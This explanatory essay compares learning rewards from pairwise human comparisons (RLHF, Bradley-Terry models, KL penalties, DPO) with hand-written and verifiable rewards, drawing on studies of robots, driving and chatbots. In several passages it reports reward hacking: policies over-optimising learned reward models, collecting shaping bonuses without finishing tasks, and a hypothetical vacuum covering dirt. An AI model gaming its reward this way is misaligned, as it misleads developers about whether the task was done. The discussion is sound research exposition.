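# When to learn from pairwise human preferences instead of writing a reward function

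## Written rewards and rewards learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system produces an output, receives a number that measures how good the output was, and adjusts itself to get high numbers more often. Developers can write a program that computes this number, or they can show people two outputs at a time, ask which is better, and fit a scoring function to the answers. OpenAI used the second method to train ChatGPT, as Lambert recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A large round of human judgements can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the fitted function can be wrong in ways that a simple program would not be. Whether the second method is worth using therefore depends on the task.

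### Policies and rewards

Researchers call the system being trained the policy, and treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a landlord is refusing to return a deposit, and asks what to do. Reply A tells the user to demand an itemised list of deductions in writing, and names the body that hears such disputes. Reply B gives the same advice after three paragraphs on the history of tenancy law. The policy assigns some probability to each of these replies and to countless others.

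A reward function gives each output a number. During training, the policy produces outputs, the reward function scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The algorithm has no other information about what the developers want, so if they prefer output A to output B but a mistake in the reward function gives B the higher score, training shifts probability towards B.

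A hand-written reward is a reward function that developers write as a program or formula. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature, and 0 otherwise. That rule covers nearly everything people want from a thermostat. There is no obvious rule like it for the tenant's question. A program could count words and reward brevity, which would rank A above B, but it would also rank "No idea" above both. Yet almost anyone who reads A and B can tell which is more useful.

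### From outputs to comparisons and back

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that ability. Developers collect pairwise comparisons, in which people called raters judge which of two outputs is better. The developers then fit a neural network, the reward model, to those judgements and use it as the reward function.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version for chatbots that later ones built on. The team started with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of ordinary text. They first trained it to imitate good replies, which hired contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. This stage involves no comparisons, but it gives the developers a policy whose replies are worth comparing.

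Next the team sampled several replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and raters ranked four to nine of the replies. Ranking saves reading time because a ranking of K replies contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, such as "A is better than B". That is six comparisons for four replies and 36 for nine. To build the reward model, the team took the network that had learned to imitate, removed the final layer that produces words, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and its reply.

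The reinforcement learning then ran on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The policy wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm used the scores to adjust the policy. This step saves human labour because the reward model can score far more outputs than raters could read. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), for example, trained a summarising policy on two million of its own outputs with only 60,000 human judgements.

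As the policy changes, its replies drift away from the ones that raters saw, and the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. To correct this, researchers can sample from the new policy, collect fresh comparisons, refit the reward model and continue training. When Ziegler and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, raters preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time over one whose comparisons all came from the original model. Fresh comparisons made no visible difference when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, and the researchers suggest that the style tasks needed very little data. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from policies trained only to imitate, and some from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning.

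### Turning choices into numbers

A rater supplies a choice, and training needs a number. The usual bridge between them is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of reply A. The model then gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here exp(z) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. If the two rewards are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. A gap of 2 predicts 88%. You can also calculate the gap from raters' choices, because it equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If 80% of raters prefer A, the odds are four to one, and the gap is log 4, or about 1.39. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues,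 2017) compares these rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

These percentages are the share of raters who choose A, not how often two raters agree. If a share p prefers A, two raters picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The raters who supplied Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair of replies had been equally hard to judge, that rate would correspond to a majority of about 84% and a reward gap of about 1.6.

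Only the gap enters the formula. Rewards of 2 and 1 predict a 73% majority, and so do 102 and 101, or −5 and −6. The freedom goes further than one overall constant, because raters compare replies to the same prompt. One could add ten points to every reply about deposits and subtract three from every poem about goldfish, and no predicted choice would change:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B), whatever the value of c for that prompt

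If advice to a tenant gets a reward of 5 and a poem gets 3, the advice is not necessarily the better piece of work. The rewards also have no zero point until someone picks one. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the contractors' own replies averaged zero, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did the same with human-written summaries.

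To fit the reward model, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the model's predictions are bad. For each comparison it is

loss = −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

and training lowers its average over the whole collection. Suppose the reward model puts A ahead of B by 1. If the rater did choose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is 1.31, and the fitting procedure pushes the two scores towards each other, and past each other if enough similar judgements point the same way. When 80 of 100 raters choose A, the average loss is lowest at exactly the gap of 1.39 worked out above. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, applied to differences in reward, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. In practice few pairs ever get 100 judgements. The network pools what it learns across thousands of prompts, so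 that judgements about deposits also inform its scores for replies about broken boilers.

A learned reward model also has to predict the choices of new raters. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the held-out raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups.

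The formula assumes that all replies to a prompt sit on one scale, so the gaps between them must add up. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to some reply C, then 88% must prefer A to C. Real preferences can break this rule, and can even run in a circle. The formula also doesn't distinguish between a crowd in which everybody leans slightly towards A and one in which a fifth of the people firmly want B. It handles unanimity badly too, because if every rater chooses A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, however large the gap becomes. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted majority at 95%.

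How much these flaws matter depends on what the rewards are for. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a reward model need only rank outputs correctly, and that methods other than Bradley-Terry can also produce such a model. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of ten finished replies. Reinforcement learning usually also needs the gaps between rewards to be the right size, because it weighs them against a penalty.

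### Training against the learned reward

The penalty exists because the reward model is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality wanted. Where raters' choices were plentiful, its scores are a fair guide. Elsewhere they may be far too high, and a policy that simply maximises the score will find those places. Researchers call the result over-optimisation: the score goes on rising while real quality falls. Most developers therefore train the policy on an adjusted reward. For a prompt x and a reply y it is

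R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy now gives the reply, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a number that the developers choose. Training raises the average of R over the prompts and over the policy's own replies. The average of the logarithm is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and so the deduction is known as the KL penalty.

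If β is 0.1 and training has made reply A four times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 1.39 and the deduction is 0.14. If A has become a thousand times as likely, the deduction is 0.69. A would still come out ahead after that deduction if its reward were a full point higher than its rivals', but not if it were only half a point higher. Raising β keeps the policy closer to where it started and limits how far it can change to increase reward.

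Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic in their story-continuation experiments, where raters judged only style. Other safeguards have been adopted and later dropped, but according to Lambert most RLHF systems in 2026 still use this one.

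*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The method uses an exact formula for the best policy under the KL penalty to replace reinforcement learning with a loss much like the one above.

The same paper shows that two reward functions have the same best policy under the penalised objective if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Comparisons don't determine these constants, so the learned reward has no fixed zero point, but training doesn't need one.

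### Where the method came from

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. The motive was dissatisfaction with hand-written rewards. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt, and that may therefore cover the dirt up. It also describes cancer treatment, where designers must assign a finite value to a patient's death even if they want to avoid it above all else. Some early algorithms adjusted the policy directly to fit an expert's preferences, as direct preference optimisation does now. Others first estimated a numerical utility function, the forerunner of the reward model.

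These systems were small, and designers often had to choose by hand which features of behaviour counted. Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied it to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, because they considered programmed rewards "poor proxies for our true goals" in many language tasks. Their tasks included summarisation, which Stiennon and colleagues returned to in 2020 with larger models. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to following general instructions in 2022, and by then the name RLHF was replacing the older one.

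Developers have since returned to written rewards. Lambert describes them as now training a language model to imitate good answers and also training it on preferences and on verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The same chatbot may learn arithmetic from a program, because a sum has a right answer, and manner from raters, because there is no single right reply to the tenant.

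### Four conditions

Comparisons are the better source of reward when four conditions all hold. First, no program captures the goal well enough. Second, people can reliably tell which of two outputs is better. Third, their choices track the quality the developers want, and still do after the policy has trained hard against a model of those choices. Fourth, no cheaper source of reward works as well, whether it is a program that checks answers or another language model that applies a rubric (a list of criteria in ordinary language).

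## When a reward function is hard to write

The first condition for using comparisons is that no program captures the goal well enough. A reward function is hard to write when developers cannot, with reasonable effort, state a rule that ranks outputs as they would. The rule must also hold for strange outputs that nobody anticipated, because training will lead to them if they score well. Comparisons help much less with several other problems that make a task hard for reinforcement learning.

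### Hard to achieve, hard to judge and rarely rewarded

Some goals are hard to achieve even though their reward functions are easy to write. Factoring a very large number can take an impractical amount of computing, but a program can check two proposed factors by multiplying them once, so human raters would add nothing to the check.

When a task is hard to judge, human raters do no better than a program and may do worse. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, two of the researchers watched videos of simulated robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's own scores on table-top tasks, such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 on care tasks, such as scratching a patient's itch. Success on the care tasks depends partly on contact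 force, which is hard to see on video. One policy scored well on the benchmark even though it at one point pressed the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A written limit on force would catch this more reliably than a rater would.

A reward can also be easy to write but so hard to earn that the policy almost never receives it. In DoorKey, a grid puzzle, the policy must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. A reward for reaching the goal describes the task correctly. But in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), policies trained on that reward alone solved an 8 × 8 grid only 2.3% of the time, because random moves rarely produce the whole sequence. Success rose to 97.6% once a language model had written bonuses for intermediate steps and revised them after trial runs.

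Researchers call such bonuses reward shaping. The risk is that a policy may collect bonuses instead of finishing the task. One safe form adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from situation s to situation s′, where Φ is a number that rises with progress and γ is the factor by which the algorithm discounts later rewards. Over a whole run, these bonuses cancel except for the terms from the first and last situations, so going round in circles earns nothing. Most designers use simpler bonuses without this guarantee, and many of the failures described below began with them.

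### Four sources of difficulty

A reward function is hard to write when no sensor directly measures the desired quality. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that is supposed to trot. With a reward for forward motion, it may pull itself along by its front legs and drag the hind ones. Anyone watching can see that this isn't a trot. With some effort, developers can write a program that detects the difference, because diagonally opposite legs move together in a trot, and *ROOT* scores trotting partly from the timing of the feet's contact with the ground. Nobody has a comparable definition of moving naturally. Whether a reward function can measure a quality therefore depends on how much work developers have put into defining it, and a quality that needs human judgment now may become measurable later.

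In other tasks, each aim can be measured, but the right trade-off between them is unknown. For driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, passenger comfort and effects on the world outside the car. A designer has to combine all of these into one number, which means deciding, for example, how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid one hard stop. Passengers can usually say which of two drives they would rather have taken, and the designer can estimate the trade-off from enough of these choices.

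The right behaviour may also depend on context. Knox and colleagues point out that driving customs and the people affected differ from place to place, so one formula may not suit every region. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe how designers write a reward that works in the training scenarios they have in mind, but the same reward can produce unwanted behaviour when a robot meets new terrain. Comparisons have the same weakness if raters see only the old terrain. Their advantage is that developers can collect more comparisons on the new terrain without first working out what went wrong with the formula.

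Finally, there may be too many acceptable answers to list, as with the tenant's question about the deposit. A program could measure a reply's word overlap with one reference text, as BLEU does for translations and ROUGE does for summaries, but it would give lower scores to good replies that use different words.

### A robot backflip

The best-known example comes from the work by Christiano and colleagues on simulated robots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the team taught a backflip to Hopper, a simulated robot with a torso and a single jointed leg. They did it once from comparisons and once from a reward that they wrote themselves. The written reward, which they published as a few lines of Python, amounts to

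reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s)

at every moment of the simulation. Here b is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, and h is the height of the torso. To get p, the program multiplies the force at each of the three joints by the speed at which that joint is turning and adds up the results, so p measures how hard the motors are driving the leg. The last quantity, s, is the speed at which the robot travels backwards.

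Suppose the robot is rotating backwards at 5 radians a second with h = 1.2, p = 2 and s = 1. The bracket comes to 1 + 0.36 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.61, and the reward is 8.05. If the robot rotates forwards at the same speed, it gets −8.05. A robot that stands still gets 0 at any height, because b multiplies the whole bracket.

Rotation speed summed over time gives the angle turned, so the 1 in the bracket contributes the same total for every complete backflip, graceful or not. The other terms favour high, forceful flips that travel backwards. These are reasonable guesses at what makes a flip work, but their weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 don't follow from what a backflip is. The formula also has no term for landing on the foot or stopping after one turn.

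The team spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip. They called the result "a lot less elegant" than the backflip learned from comparisons, which needed about 900 judgements and less than an hour of one person's time, or at most four seconds per judgement. Meanwhile, the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience.

The figures come from one demonstration by the method's developers, who also judged its elegance. More time spent on the formula might have closed the gap. The case is still instructive because the task looks easy to describe. Although the designers were experts and had exact numbers for the robot's position and speed, they had to define a backflip in terms of physics to write the formula, whereas they could recognise one at a glance.

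### How practitioners design rewards

Most designers work by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy, look at what it does and adjust the reward. In a survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward this way (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*). Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had published papers on autonomous driving how they designed their rewards, and all eight who described their process said they used trial and error.

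Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward function in a session of about an hour. The task was set in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. A creature got hungry whenever it wasn't eating, could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal was to keep the creature from being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

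A reward of 1 whenever the creature is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added something to guide learning, and 53% submitted rewards whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when the two were in opposite corners.

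One participant set the reward at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. These numbers seem to rank the situations sensibly, but the best policy under them is to drink forever and never eat. The creature can earn 0.3 at almost every step by standing at the water and drinking, while a trip to the food risks thirst and −1 a step on the way back. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, but 83% of participants at some point chose numbers by judging how good each situation was by itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up.

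Trial and error also tied the rewards to particular algorithms. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In separate simulations, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well each one trained a policy. When they changed the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the first.

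The grid-world study is strong evidence that people make mistakes when they turn goals into numbers. It is weaker evidence for using comparisons instead, because the goal was easy to write and the best remedy was to write it plainly. The study also covers only one small task. Driving is closer to the cases where people disagree about what the formula should be.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They found reward shaping in 13 of them, including a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. For nine papers, they could estimate the total reward for a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes the higher total.

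Their next test measured how much risk each reward tolerates. Write G for the total reward of a trip. Driving and staying parked are equally good when the chance p of arriving safely satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose arrival is worth 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving then scores the same on average as staying parked if the car arrives on a third of its trips and crashes on the rest, so a car that crashed on 60% of its trips would score higher than a parked one. To lower the break-even point to one crash in 100,000 trips, the designer would have to set the crash at about −10 million. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. Under the strictest of them, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as those teenagers and still score as well as a parked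 car. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Comparisons would reveal the first error immediately, because every rater would prefer the parked car to the crash. Comparisons alone would not fix the second error. When raters all agree, the fitted difference in reward between the two outcomes provides little information about how many safe arrivals should outweigh one crash. A designer who knows the acceptable accident rate can calculate the crash penalty directly.

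Comparisons can also help people who write the reward themselves. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's choice in each pair, and the total reward each clip received under their own weights. Six also saw a score for how closely their weights matched the expert's choices. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs ranked as the expert ranked them minus the number ranked the other way, divided by the total number of pairs, so 12 matches and 3 mismatches give 0.6.

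Policies trained on this group's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group's. The difference was statistically significant by the usual test, but its size is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people. Both groups found the work laborious, averaging 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues then fit rewards to the preferences automatically.

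### Preferences that no step reward can express

In these examples a good reward existed, but people had trouble finding it. For some other tasks, no reward of the standard kind makes the wanted behaviour score highest, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. The standard kind, called a Markov reward, is given at each step and depends only on the current situation, the action and perhaps the situation that follows.

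One of their examples is a policy on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another requires exactly one of two things, as when a robot passes through two rooms and should switch on the lamp in only one of them. Let v be the extra reward for switching on the lamp in the second room. Switching it on should be better than leaving it off if the first lamp is off, and worse if the first lamp is on, so v would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

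The contradiction disappears if the robot's description of its situation includes whether the first lamp is on, because v can then differ between the two cases. But the designer has to know in advance that this piece of history matters. Abel and colleagues left out rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that learning such a reward is generally impractical.

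They also checked how common the problem is. In small random environments, typically with four situations and three actions, they drew 200 sets of acceptable policies at a time and computed whether any Markov reward could make exactly those policies best. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks of three kinds: tasks with several separate objectives, tasks where the spread of outcomes matters as well as the average, and "modal" tasks, which concern what a system could do as well as what it does.

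These theorems also limit learned rewards of the same form. The reward models that Christiano and colleagues fitted to clips of robot behaviour scored each step and added up the scores, so they could not have captured the two lamps without a record of the first. A reward model for chatbots reads the whole reply before scoring it, so it can in principle penalise the second joke in a reply because of the first. The theory is a reason to judge whole outputs, but it doesn't settle whether a program or a person should judge them.

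### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now draft the code for a reward function, but the quality of their drafts can vary widely. Eureka, which used GPT-4, set the pattern. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator, then writes several candidate rewards. Eureka trains a policy on each, keeps the best, and sends the results back to the model for revision. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka matched human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks but needed many full training runs. In one round reproduced in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the policy trained on the worst never succeeded.

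That search works because a score distinguishes 89% from zero. Eureka uses the benchmark's success score, which somebody had to write. Where such a score exists, there is good evidence that machine-written rewards save labour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes them as typically far better than rewards written by people.

Rewards that a model writes in one attempt are less dependable. Wang and colleagues found two common faults in them. Some gave out so many small bonuses that the policy could score well without finishing the task, and in others the model had misread what the simulator's variables meant. Feeding the symptoms back to the model so it could revise the reward raised success on a second key-and-door puzzle from 31% to 87%. Much of this benefit seems to come from warning the model about the faults, because revision no longer had a statistically reliable advantage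 when the model was given the warnings on its first attempt. The approach brought no robust gains on running and hopping tasks, where success is a matter of degree.

Style is even harder to capture in a reward function. The two researchers who rated robot videos for the benchmark also judged whether each robot moved as they would expect. Of 67 learned policies for tasks such as walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid, nine earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned similar rewards, so the problem was the benchmark's own formula, which people had written. A language model that improves its code against this formula will get better at producing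 unnatural movement.

The raters agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed the task (0.83). There were only two raters, and both had worked on the study. Still, the result casts some doubt on using comparisons to settle questions of style, because a learned reward can reproduce a shared standard only if people have one. The raters plainly shared a standard on the humanoid tasks, where 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were at the bottom of the scale, but they were often unsure about robot arms.

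In some newer systems, another model watches the videos. In the system by Sadikoglu and colleagues, a model that can interpret video describes what is wrong with the robot's gait, and a language model revises the reward code accordingly. People preferred its results to those of rival systems in 51% to 63% of comparisons, so its lead ranged from negligible to modest. One of the rivals learned its reward from a language model's preferences between recorded runs, and Sadikoglu and colleagues removed the hand-written part of its reward for their test. This rival scored 0% on trotting, compared with 80% for Eureka's written reward code, but 71% on cantering, a less regular gait, compared with 1% for Eureka's code. Because a model supplied the preferences, the test is weak evidence about human raters, but it does suggest that neither kind of reward is better for every gait, even on the same robot.

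Language models have made it much easier to turn a known goal into a reward function, but someone or something must still judge whether the resulting behaviour is what people wanted. If a person does this by watching each batch of videos and picking the best, they are already supplying comparisons, and fitting a reward model to those choices may take less time than rewriting the reward function again.

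### Answers that a program can check

Reward functions are easier to write for mathematics and programming. They can use verifiable rewards, such as a match with the known answer or a pass on a set of tests, which take little effort to apply millions of times.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made this approach famous. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, on mathematics, code and logic using only reinforcement learning. The reward was the sum of two rule-based parts with equal weight. The first part rewarded correct answers. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could find it. The second rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between designated markers.

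DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model for reasoning because it had found that policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. A rule that compares the policy's boxed number with the correct one is much harder to exploit. It also lets the policy reach the answer by a method a rater might find odd.

For general helpfulness, DeepSeek went back to reward models, building on the method it had used for its previous model, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could, such as for maths problems with definite results and code with test cases. For questions with no definite answer, such as creative writing, a reward model trained on preference data scores the reply to each question. To make the reward model harder to exploit, DeepSeek included in that data the reasoning that led to each judgement as well as the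 final score.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, notes that rules also break down in corner cases. A checker written to accept 1/2 may reject 0.5, and a set of tests may miss a bug. Developers can usually fix these faults by editing the rule, which is simpler than finding out why a neural network gives a bad answer a high score.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether checkable rewards teach reasoning and learned rewards teach conversation by varying the training prompts and the reward separately. They trained copies of a four-billion-parameter language model with the same algorithm, each on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from many school and university subjects, ordinary chat requests, or mixtures of these. The reward came either from a program or small model that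 compared the final answer with the correct one, or from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and had no access to the correct answer.

The table shows some of the results as percentages. The conversation score is the share of replies that a language-model judge preferred to a fixed baseline's replies, adjusted for length.

| Training prompts | Source of reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (MBPP) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
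|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 56.4 | 61.2 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 56.6 | 54.0 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Checker for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 59.6 | 46.5 |

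Training on chat with a reward model improved maths almost as much as training on maths with a checker, but the checker-trained model scored much lower on conversation. Changing only the reward on maths prompts made little difference to conversation, probably because replies to competition problems can differ in little besides the answer. Large gains in conversation needed both open-ended prompts and a reward model. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, the conversation scores fell to 21.9 for the chat-trained model and 8.9 for the maths-trained one, but the order stayed the same.

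This seems to contradict DeepSeek's reason for avoiding reward models, but the scale of training may explain the difference. Each of these runs made 60 rounds of updates, with about 1,000 replies per round, which may be too few for a policy to find the reward model's weak points. Yin and colleagues also suggest that a good reward model may learn something about correctness from its preference data. The checker still did better on programming and on the hardest competition problems, with 14.3% on the latter against 11.7% for the chat-trained model. Comparisons can teach more reasoning than their critics would expect in a short run on a small model, but the checker is still the safer choice for long training on problems with known answers.

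### Tasks that are only partly checkable

Many tasks have one part that a program can check and another that it can't. For example, code should pass its tests, and other programmers should be able to read it. A program can enforce line lengths and indentation. It can count comments, but a policy rewarded for comments could put a useless one on every line. Comparing two versions is an easier way to judge whether a variable's name will make sense to a colleague.

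The obvious way to combine the two is to add them. Let c be 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise, let q be a learned readability score between 0 and 1, and let w be its weight:

reward = c + wq

If w is 2, a tidy program that fails, with q = 0.9, gets 1.8. A clumsy one that works, with q = 0.2, gets 1.4, so training would favour the program that fails. Multiplying avoids this:

reward = c(1 + wq)

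Now the failing program gets 0 and the working one still gets 1.4. Every program that passes scores higher than every program that fails, and readability decides between programs that pass. Developers then need comparisons only between working programs, and raters don't have to look for bugs. This works only if the tests are thorough and everyone agrees that correctness comes first. If a small loss of correctness would be acceptable for a large gain in readability, the developers again have to find out how much weight to give each.

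Yin and colleagues faced the weighting problem in their mixed runs, where they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's scale. Using the checker for the mathematics half raised the mathematics score by 2.4 points and lowered the conversation score by 7.5 (last two rows of the table). They also tried using the two rewards in sequence. Training on mathematics with the checker first and then on chat gave 83.2 for mathematics, higher than any single-stage run, and 48.8 for conversation. In the opposite order, the chat stage brought conversation to 61.2, but the mathematics stage then lowered it to 52.2, with a final mathematics score of 80.4.

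No single reply in these runs had to satisfy both rewards, as a readable program must, so the runs are only indirect evidence about code. They do show that a checker and a reward model can work in the same training process, and that the balance between them depends on choices about scale and order, which neither reward determines.

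## Comparing outputs, scoring them and demonstrating the task

The second condition for using comparisons is that people can reliably tell which of two outputs is better. They may also be able to state the goal, demonstrate it, or score a single output, but people who can do one of these things often can't do another.

A chess beginner can state the aim of the game but can't demonstrate a win against a strong player. An experienced driver can demonstrate a smooth drive but not know whether to score it 70 or 80 out of 100. A patient can score the pain they felt under one treatment but can't compare that treatment with one they never had. Eye tests rely on patients being able to say which of two lenses is sharper, even if they can't score either one.

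In 2019, researchers at the Stanford AI Lab gave people a joystick and asked them to move a robot arm smoothly past an obstacle to a black pad. The arm has more joints than a simple joystick can control at once. Even a user with extensive robotics experience moved it in jerks and didn't quite reach the pad. It is much easier to watch two attempts and say which came closer. Comparisons suit tasks like this one if a series of them conveys enough about the goal.

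### Teaching a policy with short clips

Christiano and colleagues tested this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, all of which already had a reward function. They trained the policy on people's comparisons, hid the reward from it, and measured how much of that reward it earned. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and typically took three to five seconds to answer, so each task needed 30 minutes to five hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing.

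On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for the policy to do nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. The team also used a simulated rater that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. Human answers worked better than simulated ones on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the team had asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which made the task easier to learn.

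Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policy improved on most games but matched training on the true reward only on some. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a policy trained on the true reward with the same algorithm. A policy that steers at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any reward, but raters gave credit for getting closer. Another algorithm reached about the same level using the true reward, so the raters' feedback had made the goal easier to learn but hadn't given the policy a better goal. In Qbert, the policy never beat the first level. The team suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge.

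These results are good evidence that a policy can learn a goal from people's choices, but weaker evidence that people can judge goals nobody has written down, because the contractors worked from a written guide. For Hopper, the guide had them rank clips by how far the robot's centre moved to the right and use height to settle near-ties. Each human result on a robot also came from a single training run, and one of the researchers supplied the judgements for two of the eight tasks. The evidence for goals without a written reward comes from the backflip, a robot that ran on one leg after 800 comparisons, and a car that kept level with traffic in Enduro after about 1,300. The researchers judged those themselves.

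The original robot rewards also penalised large motor forces. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because raters can't see force in a video. The reward that the policies nearly matched therefore didn't include force, and a developer who cares about motor wear would have to add a written force penalty to the learned reward.

The team then changed one part of the method at a time, using simulated raters. On the robot tasks, fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to each clip's exact total reward, probably because the totals varied so much in size. In Atari, where the team had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better. The simulated raters gave perfect scores, so this test shows which kind of data a network learns from more easily, not how well people score. The researchers chose comparisons mainly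 because they had found people more consistent at comparing than at scoring, but they published no measurement of this.

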